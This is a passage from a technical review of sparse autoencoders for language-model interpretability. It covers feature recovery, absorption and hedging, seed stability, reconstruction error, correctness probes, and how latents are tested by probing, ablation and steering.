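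The interference is correspondingly stronger. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the reading along an absent feature's direction is typically off by about half the strength of a real feature. With 50 present in 4,096 dimensions, the error would be roughly a tenth of that strength. An encoder that computes each latent in one step will be much less accurate in the first case.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their features occur independently and real ones don't. They are right about independence, but the crowding of features in their test probably makes it harder than a real model would be, so the 7% to 9% figure is not an estimate for language models. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance even when most of its directions are wrong, and that rare features are the first it misses.

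*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a real model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and unequal frequencies, and nearest-neighbour features have a similarity of about 0.15. Its autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and gave it an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed cases. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97. The activations therefore contained information that the autoencoders failed to isolate. The 0.88 average also excludes the many features that no latent matched.

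Matryoshka did best in that test. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same synthetic data, Matryoshka came last and TopK, which the original comparison didn't include, came first. The two groups used different training details and measures of recovery, so it isn't clear which design recovers the most.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even when an autoencoder finds a feature, it may divide it among several latents or mix it with other features.

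*Splitting* occurs when several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in an autoencoder with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first.

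*Absorption* is a more troublesome form of this, because a general latent fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. Suppose every token that starts with S moves the activation one unit along a direction $s$, and the token "short" also moves it one unit along a perpendicular direction $t$. The activation is then $s$ for "snake" and $s + t$ for "short". Two different pairs of latents can reconstruct both activations exactly.

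| Decoder directions | Values on "snake" | Values on "short" | Sum on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second pair, the first latent's encoder computes $s \cdot x - t \cdot x$, which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short", so the second latent alone supplies both parts of "short". Training favours this pair because the reconstruction is equally good but the L1 penalty is lower, or, with TopK, one of the $k$ places becomes free for another latent.

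An autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S but is inactive on "short". A probe could still detect every S-word by using this latent together with the one for "short". Absorption therefore undermines the claim that a single latent stands for a property, but not the claim that the latents together predict it. A latent for mistakes in reasoning could similarly be inactive on sign errors if a narrower latent covered them.

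*Hedging* happens when there are too few latents for features that tend to occur together. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for jazz, a third of texts about jazz also mention saxophones, and no other texts do. Each feature has strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent points along the jazz direction, the reconstruction omits the saxophone feature in a third of the jazz texts, so the average squared error is 0.33. Tilting the latent 22.5 degrees towards the saxophone direction reduces the error to about 0.20.

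The latent is still active on every jazz text, so reading those texts would not reveal the problem. But its decoder direction now mixes jazz with saxophones, so using it to steer the model towards jazz would also steer it towards saxophones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results fit this account, since stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered the F1 score.

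### Do autoencoders from different seeds agree?

If autoencoders recover the model's own features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights, or *seed*, should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, and counted the two as a match if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

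By this test, 42% of the latents matched in an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open model. In one with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. Across nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs.

Latents without a match were harder to interpret on average, but many had accurate descriptions, including both of the legal latents mentioned earlier. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did.

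Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2's residual stream and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time, considerably more than in the earlier study. These autoencoders were smaller, with about 16,000 latents, and the comparison used only decoder directions. Few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

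The latents that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as stable ones. Removing four times as many of them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable latents. Their descriptions were also more superficial, with 38.9% mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that few of the 50 most important latents for GPT-2 had a match in another run. Both results can be true, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, and a few dozen very influential ones would hardly affect the average.

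Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same subspace, though their individual directions differed. They infer that each run divides the same region of activation space differently. The evidence is only suggestive, because the unstable latents effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

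### The case for a stable core

Peng and colleagues offer a theory that reconciles this variation with a fixed set of true features. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few features from a large fixed list, each with its own direction. They first prove that, if the features occur in enough combinations, there is only one efficient list. Any shorter list that still describes every representation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

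Their main theorem, the *recovery principle*, concerns autoencoders with fewer latents than there are features. Rank the features by how often they occur, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$. Let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features after the first $m$. An autoencoder with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. As $m$ grows, the remaining tail shrinks and more features pass the test. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

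The theorem requires the right number of active features and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It also allows the code to be any sparse function of the representation, whereas a real encoder computes the code in one step. The failed autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues missed 30% of the variance even though they had enough latents to reconstruct everything. Their loss was far from the best possible, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show that training can fail to reach the kind of solution it describes.

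Peng and colleagues tested three predictions using TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which are language models that turn a whole text into one vector.

- Common features should persist as autoencoders grow. About 70% of the decoder directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one.
- Autoencoders trained on different data should share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five training sets. For principal component analysis, which picks perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero.
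- Large autoencoders should recover both general and specific features. Detection was best, at every level of three known hierarchies, with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The third prediction implies that a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return. This happened with inputs that start with the letter "a". The table gives the share of these inputs that activated the best "a" latent.

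| Latents | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by the number of latents available for a family of features. With one latent, the best choice covers the whole family. With a few more, each covers the general feature plus one specific feature, as in absorption. With enough latents, the general feature gets its own again. However, the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest one, so it may have been caused more by too few active latents than by too few latents overall.

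Peng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's partly because the two papers measure different things. Peng and colleagues measure how much of a *small* autoencoder reappears in larger ones, which mostly concerns common features. Paulo and Belrose measure how much of a *large* autoencoder two seeds share, which includes many rare features. Both results are consistent with the recovery principle. For example, if the frequency of the $i$-th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of $m$. Making the autoencoder four times larger doubles that number but halves its share of the latents.

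Some of the disagreement is real. Peng and colleagues recommend larger autoencoders with enough active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that increasing either the total number of latents or the number of active latents reduced agreement between seeds. They also found that a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents shared by all nine seeds, which fits poorly with a theory that autoencoders recover common features first.

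Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on activations from inside a language model. Paulo and Belrose mainly studied MLP layers, while Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream. The evidence so far best supports a stable core of common features, along with other latents that vary with the seed and settings. If the recovery principle applies to residual streams, a feature for correctness would have a good chance of recovery only if it were common compared with the whole tail of features that the autoencoder leaves out.

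### Features that form curves or surfaces

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B instead lie on curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*. The days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation smoothly from one point to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

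An autoencoder can still reconstruct such a shape. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, four latents that point north, south, east and west can reconstruct every point, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*, where a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape and their relative values give the position on it. The autoencoder could instead use seven latents that each point at one day, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. This lowers the sparsity penalty because only one latent is active for each day, but it uses more latents.

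In practice they found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. Many overlapping latents are active, some for a narrow range of values and others for a broad one. Autoencoders captured synthetic manifolds best in tests with an intermediate number of active latents. If a model represented its confidence in an answer as a position on a curve, the autoencoder might have several latents for different levels of confidence and none that tracked confidence across its whole range.

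Manifolds could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Latents can tile a circle in many equally good ways, and different runs may learn different tilings. This would explain why Gerasimov and colleagues find that individual directions change between runs while a shared subspace remains stable. Manifolds would also make steering with a single latent unreliable, because adding one direction moves the activation off the curve.

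Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with single-direction features, because the sum of several such features traces a curve if they tend to be active in overlapping ranges. They also found small groups of latents that reproduce the shapes for dates and colours. On this account the individual directions are still the basic units, whereas Bhalla and colleagues think the whole shape should be the unit. Either way, someone who examined one latent from such a group would see only part of the concept.

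## What remains in the reconstruction error?

Whatever an autoencoder fails to represent stays in its reconstruction error. In the earlier example where no probe on the latents could tell right answers from wrong ones, the autoencoder reconstructed both as $(3, 4)$. But the errors are different:

$$(3.4, 3.7) - (3, 4) = (0.4, -0.3) \qquad (2.6, 4.3) - (3, 4) = (-0.4, 0.3)$$

Researchers call the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained *dark matter*, and since 2024 some have studied it in its own right. A probe on the reconstruction error would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

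### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of the error is the share of the variance left unexplained. The other common measure is *splicing*, in which researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, as in end-to-end training, and record how much the model's next-token loss rises.

Many papers convert this rise into a percentage called *loss recovered*, which compares it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

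$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 95%, yet the model typically gives the actual next token a third less probability than it did with the original activations. Gao and colleagues found that splicing their largest autoencoder into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much computation.

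The size of the error can also mislead if one direction has most of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured the unexplained share of the variance with and without that direction for several public sets of autoencoders. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which most of the studies below use, leaving the direction out raised the unexplained share by only 2% to 5%. For Qwen-Scope it raised the share about a hundredfold, but almost all of this increase came from a few very large activations. Without the largest 0.8% or so of activations, the shares with and without the direction were nearly the same.

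### About half of the error is linearly predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error has any structure. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on ordinary text and collected about 247,000 activations with their errors. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and held out the rest for testing.

One regression predicts the whole error vector $e$ from the activation $x$, using the matrix $B$ that minimizes the average of $\|Bx - e\|^2$. It explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. Another regression, which predicts only the error's squared length, explained 70% to 95% of the variation, often more than 90%.

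To explain this, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can express:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \text{dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ its strength. An autoencoder with $m$ latents learns roughly the $m$ most common features. Its error contains the features that have no latent, the dense part, and any mistakes on the features it did learn.

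A linear regression can easily find a feature that the autoencoder is missing. If the feature's direction $y$ is perpendicular to everything else, it contributes $(y \cdot x)\,y$ to the activation $x$. The autoencoder leaves exactly this term in the error, and the term is a linear function of $x$. Ma and colleagues showed that a sparse code also tends to omit variation spread thinly over many directions of its own, which a linear regression can find just as easily.

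The error's squared length is even easier to predict. Suppose the autoencoder misses two features with perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, which have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present, and let $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$. If only the first feature is present, the error is $2y_1$, and its squared length and $a \cdot x$ are both 4. If both features are present, both numbers are 13. The squared length equals $a \cdot x$ for any number of perpendicular features with fixed strengths, and approximately equals it when the strengths vary.

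The regression does more than correct for reconstructions that are slightly too short, although Gemma Scope's are about 10% too short. If it only made that correction, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. Simpler predictors of the error's length, such as the current token or the activation's length, also did much worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers.

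### The non-linear remainder

Part of the reconstruction error can't be predicted by a linear function of the activation. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, this nonlinear part stayed about the same size across larger autoencoders with similar L0, while the linearly predictable part shrank. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Adding latents therefore seems to recover missing features without reducing the nonlinear error.

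Engels and colleagues suspect that the non-linear part of the error consists mostly of mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces. They trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are consistent with their hypothesis but small.

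Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and the number of active latents fixed, but replaced the encoder with a search for a better code. If the encoder caused the mistakes, this should have removed them. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the non-linear part barely changed. Inaccurate decoder directions could still be responsible, since the search didn't change them.

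The remainder affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that the remainder contains undiscovered features, because adding it back would also improve the loss if it consisted of the autoencoder's own mistakes.

The error also changes when researchers intervene on the model. With TopK, a small change in the activation can swap one active latent for another, so the reconstruction changes more than the activation does. The error must then change in the opposite direction to make up the difference. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports this kind of cancellation inside a model. An analysis that changes the latents but holds the error fixed will miss this cancellation.

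### Training on a narrower kind of text

If much of the error consists of features too rare to get a latent, training an autoencoder on text where those features are common should reduce the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) tested this on medical text. It compared Gemma Scope's general autoencoders with JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2's activations for 195,000 medical questions with answers, about 50 million tokens.

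The medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general ones at every L0 and recovered more of the model's loss. Their error was smaller, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable. These results would follow from Engels and colleagues' account if the medical autoencoders had learned features that the general ones left in the error. The medical latents that O'Neill and colleagues list include ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas their list for Gemma Scope includes ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

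The gain isn't surprising, because these autoencoders were trained for this kind of text and don't need to reconstruct anything else. It means the error depends partly on the training text and isn't a fixed property of the language model or the method.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general autoencoder and trained a second, small one to predict its error on specialised text. The second autoencoder had 1,024 latents and added about five active latents per token. Adding the two outputs together gave these results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

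| Text | Explained variance, before and after | Loss with reconstruction spliced in, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. By contrast, retraining the whole autoencoder on the debates raised explained variance on them to 0.850, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Some latents had to be free to learn from the debates, but they didn't have to be trained on the error. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original autoencoder and training only those on the debates also gave an explained variance of 0.774, with slightly more active latents.

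Training text suited to capturing correctness would contain both right and wrong answers. O'Neill and colleagues' training examples each included the correct answer, which suits medical vocabulary but gives the autoencoder few wrong answers to contrast with it. In the earlier example with 70% right answers, a gap of 1 between the two groups' averages added 0.21 to the variance. The same gap would add only about 0.01 if 99% of answers were right, and 0.25 if half were. With an even mixture of a model's own right and wrong answers, leaving out the difference would therefore add much more to the reconstruction error than if nearly all the answers were right, though the difference might still be too small to get a latent.

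### Does the error contain information about correctness?

The closest experiments compare probes on the activation with probes on the reconstruction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and also tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks. The probe on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than the probe on the activation on prompts like the training ones, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations reduced the latter gap only to 0.039.

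Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information. That is probably right, but the gap appeared almost entirely on unfamiliar prompts, so the information could also have survived in a form that the probe didn't learn to use. Training a probe on reconstructions from those prompts would help settle this. Smith and colleagues also didn't probe the error, which would show more directly what the autoencoder had omitted.

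Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did use correctness labels. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of how the active latents influenced one another and the output, and trained a classifier on summary statistics of the graph. It detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic and 0.70 on school maths problems. The influence of the transcoders' errors is one of many inputs to this classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by removing whole families of them at a time, so the results don't show how much the errors alone contributed.

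Nobody appears to have published a correctness probe trained on the reconstruction error. To run this experiment, researchers would record a model's activations while it answers questions, grade the answers, and train the same kind of probe separately on the activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error $e$. All three probes would use the same labels, layer, token positions and split of questions into training and test sets.

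Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights. The reconstruction error is smaller than the other inputs, so a probe on it needs larger weights and could fail under a fixed penalty for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore rescale the three inputs to a common size and search the same range of penalties for each.

If the probe on the activation succeeds, the other two results would suggest the following:

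| Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The autoencoder kept the information |
| Fails | Succeeds | The autoencoder left it out |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both contain it, or each contains a different clue |
| Fails | Fails | It is readable only when the two are added together |

The last case can occur if the autoencoder introduces noise into the reconstruction, because the error then contains the same noise with the opposite sign. A further check needs no extra training. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the activation gives a score that splits exactly into two parts:

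$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

Researchers could compute how much of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from each part.

A probe that predicts from the reconstruction error whether an answer is correct could be detecting unfamiliar inputs instead. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses large reconstruction errors to flag such inputs, and models probably get unfamiliar questions wrong more often, so the length of the error vector alone might predict wrong answers. To check, researchers should also train one probe on only the length and another on the error rescaled to length one.

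### Small errors can matter and large ones may not

Even if a probe found correctness in the error, the model might not use it, and the error's size wouldn't show whether it did. When the error $e$ is small, replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes an output, such as the score of one possible next token, by about $g \cdot e$, where $g$ lists the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. If $g = (10, 0.01)$, an error of $(0.1, 0)$ changes the score by 1, but an error of $(0, 10)$ changes it by only 0.1, although its squared length is 10,000 times greater.

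Small errors mattered in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Training without the direction of greatest variance reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44%, although the errors in the affected models were already a tiny share of the variance. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), by contrast, better reconstruction had almost no effect on probes that used all the autoencoder's latents. Their average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 93.69% to 93.71%.

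How harmful reconstruction errors appear also depends on which random errors they are compared with. Engels and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Gurnee that reconstruction errors damage predictions more than random errors of the same length. Later work found that this difference disappears if the random errors point from one real activation towards another. This suggests that models are more sensitive to changes in the directions along which their activations vary, and that reconstruction errors tend to lie in those directions.

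Even a direct measurement of the rise in loss can miss an effect on correctness, because it averages over all tokens. An average rise of 0.01 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that one token in a hundred became much harder. In a maths solution, that token might be a minus sign on which the answer depends. A more informative test would be to replace the activations with their reconstructions, let the model answer the questions, and grade the answers. Researchers could then add back only the part of the error along the correctness probe's direction and see whether the grades recover.

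## How do researchers test what a latent represents?

Training does not label latents, so any claim that a latent detects French or faulty reasoning comes from a later test. Different tests measure when the latent is active, what its activity predicts, or how the model's output changes when researchers change the latent. The weakest tests are the most common because they are practical to run on thousands of latents.

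### Reading the texts and describing them

The simplest test is to run the language model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. This relies entirely on the reader's judgement. The strongest activations can also make a latent look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, for example, was much less specific to Arabic script when it was barely active. Nor does the reader see texts that fit the pattern but didn't activate the latent.

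Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured one such failure in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same latents stayed active. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and looked at rare latents, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. These stayed active on 64.5% of paraphrases with $k = 32$ but on only 49.7% with $k = 128$, although the reconstruction improved. Many of the lost latents had only just made it into the top $k$, so a small change in wording pushed them out. Some of these losses are correct behaviour, because a latent for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word.

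Researchers can also score a written description of a latent. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini writes a short description based on up to 15 of the texts that activate the latent most strongly. A separate copy of the model then uses the description to tell 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random ones that don't, and its accuracy is the score.

This test covers weak activations as well as strong ones, but it hardly penalises a description for being too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "hereinafter" and is described as "legal text". The description fits all 50 activating texts and perhaps one of the 50 random ones, so it scores 99%. But if the latent is active on one text in a thousand, then 100,000 ordinary texts include 100 that activate it and about 2,000 others that fit the description. Only about 5% of the texts that fit the description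 would activate it.

### Scoring a latent as a detector

To test a latent against a property chosen in advance, researchers label texts for the property and treat the latent's activity as a prediction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define the usual measures in terms of two sets, the examples where the latent is active ($F$) and the examples with the property ($A$):

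$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A selective latent is active on 400 of the answers, 360 of which are correct. Another latent is active on every answer.

| Measure | What it tells you | Selective latent | Always-active latent |
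|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the latent's active cases that are right answers | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of right answers on which the latent is active | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| F1 | Precision and recall combined | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that the latent classifies correctly | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random right answer gets a higher value than a random wrong one, counting ties as half | 0.69 | 0.50 |

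The always-active latent carries no information, but it has the better F1 and accuracy because most of the answers are right. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it scores the always-active latent at chance. But if only one answer in a thousand is wrong, a detector of wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95 could still raise mostly false alarms.

To search through many latents, researchers often compare two sets of texts, such as right and wrong answers. The simplest score is the difference between a latent's mean values on the two sets. *Cohen's d* divides that difference by the standard deviation within the sets, so latents with large values don't win automatically. The *t-statistic* measures how surprising the difference would be if it were due to chance. For two sets of $n$ texts each,

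$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

A $d$ of 0.2 gives $t = 1$ with 50 texts per set and $t = 20$ with 20,000. The larger $t$ is overwhelming evidence that the sets differ, but the difference is equally small in both cases. If the values followed bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.56. None of these scores shows what causes the difference. For example, if the right answers in the sample are shorter than the wrong ones, a latent that activates on short answers will score well.

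*Sparse probing* trains a small classifier on the $k$ latents with the largest mean difference, so it can test a single latent ($k = 1$) or a group. SAEBench, a standard benchmark, applies it to professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, none of which involves judging whether an answer is correct. Sparse probing scores the classifier's predictions on new texts, but if they come from the same source as the training texts, a misleading clue such as length will still help predict the label.

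### Why the best latent needs fresh data

Large autoencoders have so many latents that some will match almost any labels by luck. Suppose each of 100,000 latents is active on half of all texts, at random, and has nothing to do with correctness. In a set of 16 answers, the chance that a given latent is active on all the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones is one in $2^{16}$, or one in 65,536. On average, one or two of the 100,000 latents would classify all 16 answers correctly. With 100 answers, a perfect match is practically impossible, but the best latent would typically classify about 71 correctly. It would classify only about half of new answers correctly.

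If a researcher tests 100,000 latents unrelated to a concept at the usual 5% significance level, about 5,000 will appear significant by chance. Corrections for multiple tests address this problem when the researcher wants a list of real associations, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of how well the best latent works. To get that estimate, the researcher has to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another.

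In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose latents using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a separate 1,755. Such a split should keep related examples together. Huang and colleagues put each source text and its paraphrases in the same set. In a test of correctness, all answers to the same question should stay together, or a latent could score well by responding to the question instead of to whether the answer is correct.

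### Reading a latent's role from the weights

To predict the next token, a language model first turns its final residual stream into a score for each possible token, called a *logit*. Without using any texts, researchers can apply the same step to a latent's decoder direction to list the tokens that the latent would make more likely if its contribution went straight to the output.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for every latent in autoencoders for three models. One latent in Gemma-2-9B had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. They counted a latent as coherent if its ten top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of latents passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each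 threshold at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass.

They also compared each latent's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings, which shows which tokens tend to activate the latent. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers passed this input test and almost none passed the output test. In the last layer, more than half passed the output test. Many of the early latents respond to particular input tokens but would seem meaningless to someone who read only the output lists.

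Researchers can also use the weights to see how a latent affects attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng found latents that strongly influence where a particular attention head looks, and checked them by removing each one on the text where it was most active. The typical change in that head's attention was at least nine times as large as for matched latents, and often far larger. Such a latent can matter to the computation even if its top texts and top tokens look like noise. But these two tests cover only a latent's direct effect on the output and its effect on the next layer, so they could miss an important latent whose effect passes through several later layers.

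### Removing a latent

*Ablation* tests what a latent does by setting it to zero while the model runs. If latent $j$ has value $z_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, ablation replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x - z_j d_j$$

To test a latent's effect, researchers remove it, leave the other latents and the reconstruction error in place, and measure how much the model's output changes. Almost any change to an activation has some effect, so they compare the result with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength.

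Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed latents that match a single token, which is about the simplest kind of meaning a latent can have. They tested every layer in seven pairings of a model with a family of autoencoders. In 178 of 208 layers, removing these latents lowered the matching token's logit significantly more than removing the control latents did.

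The researchers' choice of latents partly guarantees this result. They selected latents whose decoder directions point along a token's input embedding. Gemma models use the same vectors to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so removing such a direction is bound to lower that token's logit. The researchers also compared these latents with control latents of similar alignment, and the effect stayed significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

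The effects were often small. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope autoencoders, removing a latent changed the token's logit by an average of −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. If nothing else changed, that would cut the token's odds by 2% and 23%, respectively. With Llama Scope autoencoders, the token's rank stayed close to its original position in 96% to 98% of cases, because other latents carried much of the same information. Many of these latents therefore contribute to the prediction but are usually not necessary for it. In the Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, the rank stayed close to its original position in only 62% to 71% of cases. The two autoencoder families cover different language models, so the difference may not come only from how the autoencoders were trained.

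Removing a group of latents can have a much larger effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied tasks in which Gemma-2-2B must follow a pattern set up in the prompt. In one task, the prompt pairs certain words with a label, and the model must produce the label when those words appear again. The researchers removed nine TopK latents together, all of which were active on nearly all examples. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% when they removed matched random groups. When they used the same method with a ReLU autoencoder on a copying task, accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random groups, so the method doesn't always find latents that matter much.

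### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

*Steering* adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation, usually to make the model do more of something. People often use one of the detector scores described above to choose the latent, but even a latent with a perfect score can fail to steer the model. For example, suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output exactly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output.

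Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary texts show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. An intervention usually pushes the activation in some other direction, and no correlation, mean difference or probe fitted to ordinary activations can determine what happens there. The model's own gradient can. This is the list of sensitivities $g$ that the previous section used for small reconstruction errors, and for ablation it gives

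$$\text{predicted effect} = -z_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$$

Detector scores depend on $z_j$, the latent's activity, but don't measure $g \cdot d_j$, the output's sensitivity to the latent's direction. A strongly active latent can have almost no effect on the output if this sensitivity is low.

One of their examples is Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance score ranked one latent first for this kind of question, but removing it hardly changed the 34.9% probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but the overall results are consistent with it. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes did so in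 17% to 35%. The probes scored so low partly because they read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect for latents that were active only earlier, and the researchers counted these predictions as misses.

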